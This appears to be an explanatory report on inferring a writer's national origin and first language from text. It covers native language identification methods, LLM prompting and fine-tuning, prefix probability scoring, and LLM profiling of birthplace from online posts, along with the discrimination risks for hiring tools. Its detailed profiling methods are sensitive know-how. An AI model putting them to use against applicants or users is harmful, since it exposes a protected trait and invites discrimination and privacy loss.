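# Inferring a writer's national origin from text, and the risks for hiring software

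## What national origin means, and why writing gives signs of it

Inferring national origin from text means estimating from someone's writing which country or part of the world they or their ancestors come from. Researchers have mostly worked on a narrower task, native language identification (NLI), which is predicting a writer's first language from text in a second language. Koppel and colleagues first framed NLI as a text-classification problem in 2005, according to *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* (2026), a study of academic English. Inferring national origin now matters to employers too, because many of them use software to process resumes, cover letters and interview transcripts. Some of that software relies on large language models (LLMs), AI systems that train on large amounts of text and can read, judge and write it. National origin is a protected trait in many countries' employment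 law, and applicants can reveal it through their writing even if they leave it off their resumes.

### A resume with no country in it

Here is an invented resume for an accounting job, without a name, an address or a country.

> Accountant with five years' experience in receivables. Passed out in 2021 and joined a logistics firm as a fresher. Handled receivables of 40 lakh a month. Preponed the month-end close by two days.
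>
> Education: B.Com., CGPA 8.1/10. 10+2, commerce stream, 91%.
>
> Languages: English, Tamil, Hindi. Interests: Carnatic violin, cricket.

An Indian recruiter would quickly recognize where this applicant is from. The signs are of two kinds. A linguistic trace is a habit of grammar, wording or phrasing that a writer carries over from a first language or from a national variety of English. A content cue is a detail in the subject matter, such as a city, a school, a festival or a listed language.

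| Words in the resume | What they point to | Family |
|---|---|---|
| "Passed out" for graduated | South Asian English; an American would think of fainting | Linguistic trace |
| "Fresher" for someone in a first job | Indian English; in Britain a fresher is a first-year student | Linguistic trace |
| "40 lakh" | South Asian counting, in which a lakh is 100,000 | Linguistic trace |
| "Preponed" for moved earlier | Indian English | Linguistic trace |
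| "10+2" | Ten years of school plus two, the usual Indian label | Content cue |
| Tamil and Hindi | Tamil alone fits India, Sri Lanka, Singapore or Malaysia; Hindi beside it makes India likelier | Content cue |
| Carnatic violin | The classical music of southern India | Content cue |
| Cricket | A dozen countries, so almost nothing | Content cue |

### Five facts that need not agree

Suppose a writer was born in Chennai, in southern India, to Tamil parents who spoke English with her at home. She now lives in Toronto and became a Canadian citizen last year. Her national origin is India, her ethnicity is Tamil, her first language is English, and her citizenship and residence are Canadian. If a program labels her first language as Tamil based on her resume, the label is wrong, but someone could still correctly infer from it that she is from India.

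National origin is the country or part of the world that a person or their ancestors come from. In its guidance on the term, the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2016), which enforces the federal ban on job discrimination, counted present countries such as Mexico, former countries such as Yugoslavia, and regions that were never countries, such as Kurdistan. Because ancestors count, a woman from Ohio whose grandparents came from Syria can face discrimination over her Syrian origin even if she has never left Ohio.

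Ethnicity is membership in a group that shares a language, a culture, an ancestry or other social traits. The EEOC's guidance treats "national origin group" and "ethnic group" as the same thing, which makes sense for a law meant to cover prejudice in any form. But the difference matters when measuring what a program has inferred, because Kurds come from several countries and India has many ethnic groups.

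A first language is the one a person learned first in childhood, and a second language is one they learned later. A person's first language is not always the one they know best. For example, a child who emigrates at five may write far better in the new language than in the old one. The term "mother tongue" adds confusion because in Singapore it refers to the language associated with a person's ethnic group, whatever the family speaks at home.

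Citizenship is legal membership of a state, and census-takers distinguish it from origin. In a paper on ethnicity, the UN Statistics Division refers to "country or area of origin as distinct from citizenship". Residence differs from both. In another paper, the division defines usual residence as the place where a person usually lives, which may not be their legal residence.

Because of these distinctions, even a program that always identified a writer's first language correctly could not reliably infer national origin. Spanish is a first language in some twenty countries, so a native Spanish speaker could come from Mexico, Colombia, Spain or Miami. Many Indians grow up with English, so their first language may not point to India. The children of immigrants usually write like the other natives around them, so their writing usually doesn't show their ancestry, which the law also protects.

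Few people state their first language publicly, so researchers often have to use a person's country as a stand-in. Rabinovich, Tsvetkov and Wintner (2018), in *Native Language Cognate Effects on Second Language Lexical Choice*, used the country that users of the discussion site Reddit had attached to their profiles. They left Belgium and Switzerland out of their main analysis because those countries have several languages. When checking how proficient their foreign writers were, they also left Americans out of the native-speaker group, because so many people in the United States are immigrants. They called the country label an accurate but imperfect stand-in.

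### How a first language leaves traces

Linguistic traces are explained by the theory of cross-linguistic influence, also known as transfer. It holds that a person's languages affect each other, and that the stronger or earlier one shapes how the person uses the other. Transfer helps the learner and leaves no noticeable sign where the two languages work alike, but it can produce errors or odd choices where they differ.

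In 1957 the linguist Robert Lado argued that systematically comparing a learner's first language with the new one can predict which patterns the learner will find hard. This approach, called contrastive analysis, was soon criticized for predicting badly, and for decades the dispute relied on small case studies. Berzak, Reichart and Katz (2016) tested it on a larger scale in *Contrastive Analysis with Predictive Power*, using 1,228 English exam essays by upper-intermediate learners with 14 first languages. Annotators had marked every error in the essays. Among the 20 most common kinds of structural mistake, the shares of 16 differed by first language.

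Leaving out an article or similar word ("I went for interview") was the error that depended most on the writer's first language. Its share of the errors differed clearly in 57 of the 91 possible pairs of languages. The best predictor of this mistake was a first language that has no articles. Among Japanese speakers, the mistake made up 20% of the structural errors, against about 12% for the other languages. Word order errors, such as "Probably our homes will be" for "Our homes will probably be", also varied by first language. Learners were more likely to leave out a pronoun ("because is the best conference") if their first language marks the subject on the verb, as Spanish and Italian do, so that a separate "it" seems unnecessary.

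For each of the 14 languages, the team trained a statistical model only on the other 13, then used a database of the world's grammars to predict the mix of errors its speakers make in English. For every language, the predictions were closer than a plain average, and the typical miss shrank by 21.8%. Lado was therefore right about the direction, but most of the miss remained. Some of that is surely noise, since the smallest group had only 63 essays.

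Contrastive analysis does not explain every error. Four kinds showed no dependence on the writer's first language: an unneeded article ("at the Cornell University"), an unneeded preposition, a wrongly formed noun ("working place") and a wrong conjunction. The theory does not readily explain why dropping an article depends on the first language when adding one does not. Learners of English make many of the same mistakes whatever their first language. Even where the theory works, it predicts rates for groups. Plenty of Japanese speakers never drop an article, and those who do make the same mistake as speakers of Korean or Russian.

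Skilled writers make few of these errors, but their word choices still reflect their native language. Rabinovich and colleagues studied this in Reddit users whose English was close to that of native speakers on measures of vocabulary and sentence structure. These writers favour English words that have cognates in their own language, meaning similar words that share an ancestor or were borrowed from one language into the other. English has many near-synonyms with different origins, one Germanic and one Latin, and the team collected 540 such sets. After they removed words that any country overused for cultural reasons, such as *hockey* for Canada, the remaining ordinary vocabulary still differed between countries. When choosing between *hinder* and *impede*, Germans wrote *hinder* 91% of the time and Spaniards 69%, which fits German *behindern* and Spanish *impedir*. French writers used *approbation*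 48 times, compared with five times in the same amount of British text.

A clustering program used only such choices to sort the English of 31 countries into native English, Germanic, Romance and Balto-Slavic groups that roughly match the history of the languages. It grouped Mexico with the Romance-speaking countries of Europe, which illustrates that the traces follow language rather than country. Some countries did not fit the pattern. The program grouped Romania with the Slavic countries, which the team attributed to long contact in the Balkans, and Iceland with the Romance ones, which they could not explain.

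The tree needed a sample of half a million sentences per country, but a resume contains a handful of word choices. How strongly one choice indicates a writer's origin depends on the base rate, meaning each group's share of the pool. Suppose a pool has ten Germans for every Spaniard, and each person writes either *hinder* or *impede* once. On the Reddit figures, the ten Germans together would use *impede* 0.91 times on average, and the Spaniard 0.31 times. About three in four uses of *impede* would come from a German, even though a Spaniard is more than three times as likely to choose the word.

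Some traces are much more specific, such as false friends, which are words that look alike in two languages but mean different things. In *Robust Native Language Identification through Agentic Decomposition*, Uluslu, Kew and colleagues (2025) give the example of an Italian who writes "sensible" for "sensitive" because of *sensibile*. They also look for idioms translated word for word. Other traces are habits of arrangement and courtesy, such as opening a cover letter with "Respected Sir" and closing it with "Thanking you". These habits may be most of the traces left in fluent, edited prose. *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?* describes the traces in published research papers as preferences for certain structures and patterns, which linguists call rhetorical transfer, with few outright errors.

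National varieties of English need separate handling, because transfer from the writer's first language does not explain them. The accountant from Chennai writes "preponed" because everyone around her used it. English is her first language, and "preponed" is correct in Indian English. NLI in the strict sense does not apply to her, since she is not writing in a second language, yet her wording points to India more specifically than a missing article points to Japan.

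### Content cues

Recognizing content cues takes no theory of language. Someone who mentions the *Abitur* probably went to school in Germany. A single phrase can contain both a content cue and a trace. Uluslu and colleagues cite "making my Abitur" as a German learner's cultural reference, but the verb is also a trace of German, because German speakers "make" the exam where English speakers take or pass it.

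Resumes contain many such cues. Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, used them in an experiment in Singapore, whose main ethnic groups are Chinese, Malay and Indian. They generated 100 resumes for real local job postings, with placeholders for names, and then filled in four optional fields: languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. One version might list Tamil, the Indian orchestra, and helping with crowds at the Thaipusam procession. Another might list Malay and the martial art silat, and a third Mandarin and the Chinese chess club. The qualifications were the same in every version.

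When the team asked LLMs for the applicant's ethnicity, the models were nearly always right from the listed languages alone. Languages didn't help them infer gender, but activities, volunteering and hobbies each added a little until the models were almost always right. Weak cues usually add up this way, so deleting the most obvious one may achieve little. The experiment makes the task look easier than it is, because the team deliberately chose stereotyped markers, and many real applicants list only English as a language and running as a hobby. The markers also indicate ethnicity within Singapore and are weak evidence of foreign birth, since a Tamil-speaking applicant's family may have lived there for generations.

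US practice already recognises that such cues are closely linked to national origin. *National Origin Discrimination*, from the University of Tennessee's County Technical Assistance Service (CTAS), lists surnames and attendance at schools, churches, temples or mosques associated with a group among the things an employer may not hold against an applicant. An EEOC fact sheet adds accent and the linguistic characteristics of an ethnic group, so both kinds of sign appear in official descriptions.

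When content cues conflict with linguistic cues such as grammar, LLMs tend to follow the content. Uluslu and colleagues took essays by French, German, Italian and Spanish speakers and added a postscript that fitted the wrong country, such as a remark about drinking espresso standing at the bar. Although the prompt told the models to ignore the postscript, two of the three went from nearly always right to roughly chance. Such a program may therefore classify an applicant who mentions spending a year in Rome as Italian, even if the grammar suggests otherwise.

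### Where the text enters hiring

Hiring software processes text at several stages, and the mix of signs of national origin changes from one stage to the next. Recruiters search profile databases by keyword, so the signs there are mostly content, such as job titles, schools and places. Ranking tools compare resumes with a job posting. Some score each resume separately and shortlist the highest scorers, while others compare two applicants directly. Resumes reveal little about a writer's grammar because everyone writes them in fragments. "Managed team of six" lacks a subject and an article whether the writer comes from Japan or the United States, so the strongest sign of origin in the learner essays mostly disappears.

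Cover letters and written answers to application questions contain full sentences, so they show a writer's use of articles, idioms and forms of politeness, unless the applicant has had an LLM smooth them out. Interview transcripts contain the most signs of origin, since people rarely edit what they say aloud, and speech-recognition errors may add more. Tan and colleagues discuss a 2025 experiment in which Rao and colleagues found that LLMs rated Indian interview transcripts below British ones, with no explicit mention of who the speakers were, and linked the gap to features of the language.

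That result shows why it matters to distinguish explicit tools from implicit ones. An explicit tool outputs a label, such as "probable origin: India" or "first language: Tamil". An implicit tool outputs only a score or a ranking, but signs of origin in the text affect it. In the Singapore experiment, the same models did both. They named an ethnicity when the team asked for one. When the team asked only which applicant was better, or for a score out of 100, the models generally rated resumes with Chinese or Caucasian markers above those with Malay or Indian markers.

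The word "Tamil" might lower a score directly, through associations in the training text, without the model first inferring the applicant's ethnicity or origin. The effect on the applicant is the same either way, and a Chinese Singaporean who learned Tamil might be marked down too. The distinction matters to anyone checking the tool, because an auditor can find an explicit label in a database field and an employer can delete it. An implicit response shows up only when someone changes the signs and watches the scores, as in a paired test, which compares applications that are identical except for one sign.

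Asking the tool for its reasons is a poor substitute. In the espresso experiment, the models' written explanations never mentioned the postscript, and some cited grammar rules that do not exist.

### Terms for judging the outcome

A proxy is a feature that can stand in for a protected trait because the two tend to occur together. In Singapore, for example, listing Tamil as a language on a resume is a proxy for Indian ancestry. The selection-rate ratio is the lowest selection rate of any group divided by the highest, so 1 means equal rates. If a tool shortlists 12 of 100 applicants who list Tamil on their resumes and 20 of 100 who don't, the ratio is 0.6. Under the four-fifths rule, a US rule of thumb, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning of discrimination.

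Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait. Disparate impact means that a neutral practice harms one group more than others without justification. A filter that rejects everyone with the label "India" is disparate treatment. A ranking tool that has no such label, but whose scores drop when Tamil appears, looks more like disparate impact. US federal agencies have been abandoning disparate impact as a basis for discrimination claims. In 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, said it would stop bringing cases that rest on it, according to Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases*. By October the EEOC had sent the White House a proposal to rescind decades-old guidelines that help employers avoid inadvertent discrimination in hiring, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact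 Guidance*.

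## How programs identify a writer's first language, and how often they are right

Most of the evidence on accuracy comes from research on native language identification (NLI), because language exams provide thousands of essays by people whose first language is on record. Accuracy rose from about 80% on five languages in 2005 to 96% on nine in 2026. Job applications are harder to classify than the texts in these tests in several ways, so the design of each test matters as much as its score.

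### The first systems and the shared tasks

In *Determining an author's native language by mining a text for errors* (2005), Koppel and colleagues used automatic tools to count mistakes and stylistic quirks in a text, then trained a classifier on the counts. It correctly identified the writer's first language for about 80% of essays by learners from five language backgrounds, compared with 20% for random guessing.

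The essays came from the International Corpus of Learner English, a collection of college students' writing that most of the field then relied on. Tetreault, Blanchard and Cahill (2013), in *A Report on the First Native Language Identification Shared Task*, pointed out that its topics were biased and that some characters appeared only in essays by speakers of certain languages. A program could therefore score well by spotting a topic or a stray symbol. Brooke and Hirst (2012) had already presented strong evidence against trusting results from training on one part of the collection and testing on the rest, a method called cross-validation.

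The 2013 shared task was a competition in which every team worked on the same data to identify writers' first languages. The organisers used TOEFL11, a new set of 12,100 essays from the TOEFL English exam, with 1,100 for each of eleven first languages: Arabic, Chinese, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Japanese, Korean, Spanish, Telugu and Turkish. They spread the eight essay topics over the languages as evenly as they could. The test was closed-set, meaning every writer's first language was one of these eleven, so random guessing would be right about 9% of the time. The best of the 29 teams reached 83.6% accuracy.

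Three teams also classified the same test essays after training only on texts from elsewhere, and the best was right on 56.5% of them. Smaller training sets caused part of the drop in accuracy. The teams had particular trouble with Hindi and Telugu, for which they found so few learner essays that one team used tweets, news articles and machine-translated blogs instead. Still, the result suggested early on that a program trained on one kind of writing may do badly on another.

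A 2017 contest tested programs on new essays. According to Malmasi, Evanini and colleagues (2017), in *A Report on the 2017 Native Language Identification Shared Task*, the best system scored 0.88 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines how many cases a program finds with how many of its answers are right. A simple program that counted single words scored 0.71. A team from Groningen used only short strings of characters and tied for first place, because its score differed from the best by no more than chance could explain. The same team found that accuracy could drop considerably when it left an essay topic out of the training data, so its program had probably learned, in part, how each group writes about a given topic.

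### Counting sequences

Most of the leading systems in those contests worked in a similar way. They first cut a text into n-grams, which are overlapping runs of one or more words, characters or parts of speech, such as noun and verb, which another program labels. "I went for interview" contains the word pairs "I went", "went for" and "for interview". It also contains a preposition followed directly by a singular noun, a part-of-speech pair that "for an interview" lacks because the article comes in between. Character n-grams capture spelling habits and pieces of words, so they also reflect a preference for Latin or Germanic vocabulary.

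The program turns each text into a list of n-gram frequencies, usually adjusted so that n-grams common across texts count for less. Most teams then used a support vector machine (SVM). In training, it gives every n-gram a positive or negative weight for each language, choosing the weights that best separate that language's essays from all the others. To classify a new text, it multiplies each frequency by its weight for a given language and adds up the products. It repeats this for every language and picks the one with the highest total.

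Suppose, with invented numbers, that the preposition-noun pair has a weight of +0.4 for Japanese and −0.3 for German. An essay with a frequency score of 2 for that pair gets 0.8 added to its total for Japanese and 0.6 subtracted from its total for German. One pair has little effect, but an essay contains hundreds or thousands of n-grams, and the small amounts add up. Researchers can also read the weights to see which habits the program relies on. However, the method doesn't separate linguistic traces from content cues. If Japanese writers in the training essays often mention Tokyo, "in Tokyo" also gets a large weight for Japanese.

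### Asking a language model for a label

The easiest way to identify a writer's first language with an LLM is to ask it. A typical prompt tells the model to act as a forensic linguist, lists clues such as spelling errors, word choice and grammar, and asks for only the name of a language, in a fixed format. The prompt also lists the candidate languages in a closed-set test, but not in an open-set test. The model needs no labelled examples, so anyone with access to a chatbot can do this.

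Ng and Markov (2025), in *Leveraging Open-Source Large Language Models for Native Language Identification*, compared five small open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, with OpenAI's GPT-4 on TOEFL essays by writers with eleven different first languages. In an earlier study, GPT-4 had scored 91.7% when given a list of the possible languages and 86.7% without it. The small models scored between 13.6% and 56.8% with the list. When a model named a language that wasn't on the list, Ng and Markov asked again, up to five times. The weakest model, Google's Gemma, answered "French" for most essays.

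The open-set figure is more relevant to hiring, since an employer can't know in advance which languages its applicants speak. But that test included only essays by learners of English, so it doesn't measure how well the model handles native speakers.

### Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means continuing a model's training on examples of one task. For NLI, each example is an essay labeled with the writer's first language. The training procedure gives the model the essay, compares its answer with the label, and slightly adjusts the model's parameters to make the correct label more probable. Ng and Markov used a variant that needs less computation because it trains only a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged.

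Training on TOEFL11's 9,900 training essays raised Gemma's accuracy from 13.6% to 90.3%, close to GPT-4's. A model that does very poorly when simply prompted may therefore do well after a modest amount of training. This training requires hundreds of labelled texts per language, preferably of the kind the program will later have to judge.

### Scoring the text under each candidate language

Uluslu, Gales and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring L1 Backgrounds from L2 English with LLM Token Probabilities*, inferred a writer's first language from the probabilities an LLM assigns to text, without asking the LLM directly. An LLM assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word, based on the text before it. The team put a sentence in front of each essay, such as "An English learner whose first language is Turkish wrote the following text", and measured how probable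 the essay was after it. Then they replaced "Turkish" with the next candidate language and measured again.

The procedure for one essay goes as follows:

1. Put a candidate language ℓ into the opening sentence, giving the prefix c(ℓ).
2. Run the model over the prefix and the essay, and record the probability of each essay token given everything before it.
3. Take the logarithm of each probability and add them up, leaving out the tokens of the prefix itself.
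4. Repeat for every candidate and choose the language with the highest total.

As a formula, with x₁, x₂ and so on for the tokens of the essay, the score is

S(ℓ) = Σₜ log p(xₜ | c(ℓ), x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, but it avoids numbers too small for a computer to handle. Earlier researchers trained a separate language model on each group's essays and compared how well each model predicted a new text. This method uses a single general-purpose model and changes only the name of the language.

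Suppose an essay gets a total of −412 after the Spanish prefix and −415 after the Italian one. The program picks Spanish, because −412 is higher. The totals are natural logarithms, so a difference of 3 means the essay is e³, or about 20, times as probable under the Spanish prefix as under the Italian one. Forensic scientists call this number a likelihood ratio, the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the other is.

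Turning a likelihood ratio of 20 to 1 for Spanish over Italian into a probability also requires the base rate, which is how common speakers of each language are among the writers being tested. If the two groups are the same size, the chance that the writer's first language is Spanish rather than Italian is about 95%. If there are ten Italian speakers for every Spanish speaker, the odds fall to 2 to 1, or 67%. A probability is calibrated if it matches how often the answer is right, so 95% of the texts given a 95% chance of Spanish should be by Spanish speakers. The program also compares only the languages on its list, so an essay by a Portuguese speaker or a native English speaker from Ohio still gets a highest-scoring language, even if the writer's own language isn't on the list.

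Even the ratio of 20 to 1 is doubtful, because it comes from a model's estimate of how Spanish and Italian speakers write, and small errors in that estimate add up over a text. In an essay of 150 tokens, a gap of 3 is an average of 0.02 per token. If the word "Spanish" made the model rate each token 2% more probable for reasons unrelated to the writer, that alone would produce a ratio of 20 to 1. Longer texts would give more extreme ratios without any better evidence. The wording of the prefix also matters. On speech transcripts, the sentence about an English learner gave poor results, and the team had to write one that mentioned a transcript.

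To calibrate the scores, someone would have to run the method on texts by writers from the relevant pool whose first languages are known, then fit a correction. Uluslu, Gales and colleagues measured accuracy, which depends only on which candidate language scores highest.

The method can show how much each word in a text contributes to the result. In one sentence by a Turkish speaker, the odd use of "mingle" scored 0.33 higher under the Turkish prefix than the average of the nine candidates, making it about 1.4 times as probable as average. A single odd word is weak evidence, like a single use of *hinder* or *impede*.

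### How accurate prefix scoring is

The team tested prefix scoring with the 8-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta. Before scoring, they masked personal names, places, nationalities and words in other languages. These are the results for the larger version on full texts, with the same number of texts for every language in each test.

| Test | Candidate languages | Texts | Average length | Accuracy | Guessing |
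|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOEFL exam essays | 9 | 900 | 348 words | 96.0% | 11% |
| Write & Improve 2024, a Cambridge collection of learners' essays | 9 | 450 | 193 words | 92.0% | 11% |
| Transcripts from a spoken business-English test | 6 | 270 | 472 words | 84.1% | 17% |

All three beat the best earlier results, which came from GPT-4o, though the 0.8-point margin on the transcripts amounts to only about two speakers. Accuracy was lowest on the transcripts, even though they were the longest texts and had the fewest candidate languages. Speech-recognition errors and the hesitations of spoken English may explain this, but the tests also differ in other ways, including the mix of proficiency levels.

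Prefix scoring was more accurate than asking the model for a label on every test, at every text length and with both versions of the model. With full texts, the smaller version was roughly half as accurate when asked for a label as when used for scoring. The rented computing for the whole study cost under $19, so doing this requires neither much money nor a leading model.

The team tested how much text the method needs by cutting each text to its first 50, 100, 150, 200 and 250 words. Accuracy generally rose with length, often with large gains between 50 and 150 words. Beyond that, the improvement tended to slow, with an occasional small dip, but accuracy on the transcripts kept improving when the team used them in full. A short answer on an application form is in the range where extra words still raise accuracy steeply, while a full-page cover letter is usually past it.

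Many of the remaining mistakes are between languages spoken near each other. Ng and Markov found that both GPT-4 and their fine-tuned Gemma tended to label Hindi speakers' essays as Telugu, and that GPT-4 confused Bulgarian with Russian. Confusing Hindi with Telugu matters little for inferring national origin, because both languages point to India. A program's accuracy on language can therefore understate its accuracy on country. It can also overstate it when a language is spoken in many countries, as Spanish is.

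### What the scores rest on

Much of the success of an LLM not trained for this task comes from vocabulary. In *Investigating Linguistic Abilities of LLMs for Native Language Identification*, Uluslu and Schneider (2025) took TOEFL essays by French, German, Italian and Spanish speakers and replaced the content words with part-of-speech labels, keeping punctuation and function words such as "the" and "that". For example, "make products seem much better!" became "make N seem much J !". The larger Llama 3.1 model's accuracy fell from 96.5% on the full text to 55.2% on the altered essays, where random guessing would get 25%. An SVM trained on part-of-speech sequences got 76.2%, so the altered essays still held much information that the LLM was not using.

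That 41-point drop doesn't measure how much the model relies on content cues, because the masking also removes linguistic traces such as false friends and cognates and leaves a text unlike almost anything in an LLM's training data. In the prefix study, accuracy stayed at 96% with names and places masked, so models probably rely mostly on ordinary word choice and use explicit cues as a shortcut when they are available. Those cues can mislead them, as the espresso postscripts of Uluslu, Kew and colleagues did.

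After training, a model can identify a writer's first language from structure alone. When Uluslu and Schneider fine-tuned the smaller Llama on the skeletons, it reached 89.2%. German speakers were the easiest to identify. They wrote "there is" more often than the others, used more relative clauses, and favoured "one can say", which mirrors the German *man kann sagen*. An applicant who deleted every city, school and festival from a cover letter would leave these patterns in place.

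Recent LLMs' scores on TOEFL11 may also be inflated, because it has been a standard benchmark for over a decade and its essays may well have been in their training data. In *Multilingual Native Language Identification with Large Language Models*, Goswami, Zampieri and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-4, when asked for a label, scored an F1 of 0.83 on TOEFL11 and 0.39 on another set of English exam scripts. This gap is consistent with leaked test data but doesn't prove it, because the second set was harder for other methods too. It has sixteen languages and far fewer texts to train on, and a conventional ensemble of classifiers fell from 0.82 to 0.46.

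The newer results suggest leakage is a smaller problem. The Write & Improve collection and the speech transcripts were not public when Meta released the Llama models, and accuracy on them was still 92.0% and 84.1%, respectively. Leakage might explain some of the four-point gap in accuracy between the TOEFL essays and Write & Improve, but so could the shorter length of the Write & Improve essays.

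### From exam essays to other writing

Exam candidates write under time pressure about set topics, and their essays contain mistakes that editing would have removed from the papers studied in *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*. In *Cross-Genre Native Language Identification with Open-Source Large Language Models*, Nicholls and Alperin (2025) tested whether a program trained on essays also works on Reddit comments. They fine-tuned the smaller Llama 3.1 model on TOEFL11, where it reached 90.0% accuracy. For the Reddit test, they used comments by users from six groups, joined each user's comments into a text of about 1,200 tokens, and masked nouns to hide the topics. Accuracy was 78.7%, compared with 46.3% for the same model without fine-tuning and 17% for guessing.

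Transfer from Reddit to TOEFL essays worked better than the reverse. A model fine-tuned on Reddit comments from five groups scored 93.8% on the TOEFL essays, slightly more than the 92.0% it scored on unseen Reddit users. Nicholls and Alperin suggest that exam essays are easier because intermediate learners make more visible errors. If so, a model's score on TOEFL essays is a poor guide to how well it would do on job applicants, many of whom are fluent.

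The Reddit labels are also less precise than the exam labels. They are the same profile countries that Rabinovich, Tsvetkov and Wintner used. Indian users could have been Hindi or Telugu speakers, so the test counted either answer as correct. The groups also discuss different topics, such as refugees among German users and Islam among Turkish users, so some topical hints may have survived the masking.

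Nicholls and Alperin also tested whether models could tell if a writer is a native speaker of English, which is closer to the task an employer's software might perform. Without fine-tuning, the models did no better than chance. After fine-tuning on Reddit text, the larger of the two models was right 98.7% of the time on texts of about 1,200 tokens. Its accuracy fell to 87.6% on texts of 150 tokens and to 75.0% on a small set of essays from another source.

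A program that detects second-language writers with 87.6% accuracy can still be wrong about most of the people it flags if few applicants are second-language writers. Suppose 100 of 1,000 applicants are, and the program is equally accurate for both groups. It would flag about 88 of the 100, along with about 112 of the 900 native speakers, so more than half of the people it flagged would be native speakers.

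### Languages other than English

Employers in Oslo or Milan read applications in Norwegian or Italian, and asking an LLM to name the writer's first language works much less well in those languages than in English. Goswami and colleagues tested GPT-4 on learners' texts in three languages besides English. They used F1 scores to compare simple prompting with fine-tuning and with a conventional ensemble trained on part-of-speech sequences.

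| Language of the texts | First languages | GPT-4, asked for a label | Conventional ensemble | GPT-4, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 14 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.78 |
| Norwegian | 10 | 0.51 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Portuguese | 5 | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.86 |

Goswami and colleagues attribute the weak prompting results to the models' focus on English. That is plausible, but GPT-4 did hardly better on the sixteen-language set of English scripts (0.39), so the language of the text can't fully explain the results. The fine-tuned results show that learners leave usable traces of their first language in all three languages. GPT-4 is several generations old, and a current model might need less fine-tuning.

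### Birthplace and location from online posts

In native language identification (NLI), the topic of the text usually reveals little about the writer, so the program has to rely on style. Other researchers let LLMs use everything in a person's posts to infer personal facts, including where they live and where they were born. Birthplace is much closer to national origin than first language is.

Later work builds on *Beyond Memorization* (2023), by Staab, Vero and colleagues. They read 5,814 comments from 520 Reddit profiles and labelled whatever they could work out about each person under eight headings, such as age, income, location and place of birth. They then asked nine LLMs to infer the same facts from the comments. GPT-4 did best, agreeing with the labels 85.5% of the time overall, 86.2% on location and 92.7% on place of birth. In one example, GPT-4 placed a writer in Melbourne from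 a complaint about being stuck at a junction "waiting for a hook turn", a manoeuvre that drivers make there.

The 92.7% accuracy for birthplace is less reliable than it looks. Only 41 profiles had a birthplace label that the researchers were reasonably sure of, so the figure means 38 correct answers. The researchers inferred these labels from the posts and did not check them against the people's actual birthplaces. They could not tell where most of the 520 people were born, so the score covers only people whose posts contained clues. It shows that an LLM can pick up nearly every clue that a careful reader with a search engine can, at about a hundredth of the cost.

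Staab and colleagues also ran the comments through a commercial anonymisation tool that removes details such as places, names, organisations and dates. GPT-4 still got the location right about 55% of the time, because local phrases and context remained.

Newer systems split the work into stages. *Automated Profile Inference with Language Model Agents* (2025) presents AutoProfiler, in which one LLM agent extracts clues from posts, another plans what to look for, a third retrieves earlier material, and a fourth checks and merges the conclusions. On SynthPAI, a set of comments that an LLM wrote for invented people, AutoProfiler with GPT-5 got location right 89.7% of the time and place of birth 94.8% of the time. A single prompt to GPT-5 got 84.5% and 89.4%, so the agents added about five points to each. With GPT-4, profiling one Twitter account took about 30 seconds and cost about 59 cents.

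Khan, He and colleagues (2026), in *GraphProfiler*, tested three methods on the same benchmark with GPT-4o. Accuracy on place of birth was 92% for a single prompt, 100% for AutoProfiler and 92% for their own system. An answer counted as correct if it got the broader region right, which is lenient for finding someone's home but about right for national origin. The perfect score may not hold for real users, who don't reveal clues as reliably as the invented people in the benchmark.

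GraphProfiler adds a record of which posts led to each inference. It turns a person's posts into a network of linked facts, each tied to its source, and cites the links behind every answer. On real Reddit histories, where Khan and colleagues could test only age and sex, the system typically cited about 3% of a person's posts. On the synthetic profiles, the cited posts alone were enough to recover 58.2% of the attributes, compared with 4.9% for the same number of random posts. A long history helps mostly because it is more likely to contain the few posts that matter, so a short cover letter with one revealing sentence could be just as informative.

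*On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) gives an example of how ordinary such clues can be. The writer complains about traffic near the Industrial Area roundabout, a crowded mall before the sunset prayer, and paying 28 for snacks and *karak*, a spiced tea. The writer never names a country, but together the details suggest that they live in Qatar. Most people who live there are foreigners, so a program that recorded the writer's origin as Qatari would probably be wrong.

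In *Beyond PII*, Wang and Feamster (2026) asked 240 people in the United States to judge which snippets of text would let an LLM infer personal facts. The participants did only a little better than chance.

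## How well this works on the writing of job applicants

No published study appears to have measured NLI on real resumes or cover letters from people whose first languages are known, so the accuracy of a hiring tool that tried it is unknown. Benchmark figures such as GPT-4's 91.7% on exam essays are a poor guide to it, because job applicants often write better than exam candidates, revise more, and use software that corrects or rewrites their text. Related studies suggest that skilled writing is somewhat harder to classify, and that rewriting by an LLM removes most of the signal.

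### The closest test on real resumes

*Invisible Signals* (Buyreu Real, 2025), a master's thesis at Universitat Pompeu Fabra in Barcelona, used real resumes from people living in the European Economic Area or Switzerland. They had donated the resumes to a research project and answered a survey that asked whether they saw themselves as foreign in the country where they lived. Buyreu Real trained DistilBERT, a small language model, to predict that answer from the resume.

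Of the 834 resumes in this test, 62% came from people who never saw themselves as foreign. The model was right 64% of the time, barely better than the 62% a program would get by labelling everyone local. It found 62% of the people who felt foreign, all of whom such a program would miss, but almost half of those it labelled foreign were local.

The model relied mainly on place names. It was right 67% of the time when given only words for places, and 55% when given everything else. "Colombia", "Buenos Aires" and "Lima" were among the strongest signs of a foreign applicant. The research project had also machine-translated the resumes into English, which replaced the applicants' own grammar and phrasing, so we can learn almost nothing about linguistic traces from this test.

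Even the 64% is a rough figure. Buyreu Real ran each version of the test at least ten times with different settings and reported the best run. A control version, which should have had no words left in it, still scored 59%. The model gave different answers for different inputs in that version, which would be impossible if they were all blank, so some text probably survived the deletion.

### Skilled writers

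According to *Identification of a Writer's Native Language*, advanced learners rely on their first language much less than intermediate learners do. At high levels, learners from every background have the same difficulties with English. If so, programs should do worse on professionals than on exam candidates.

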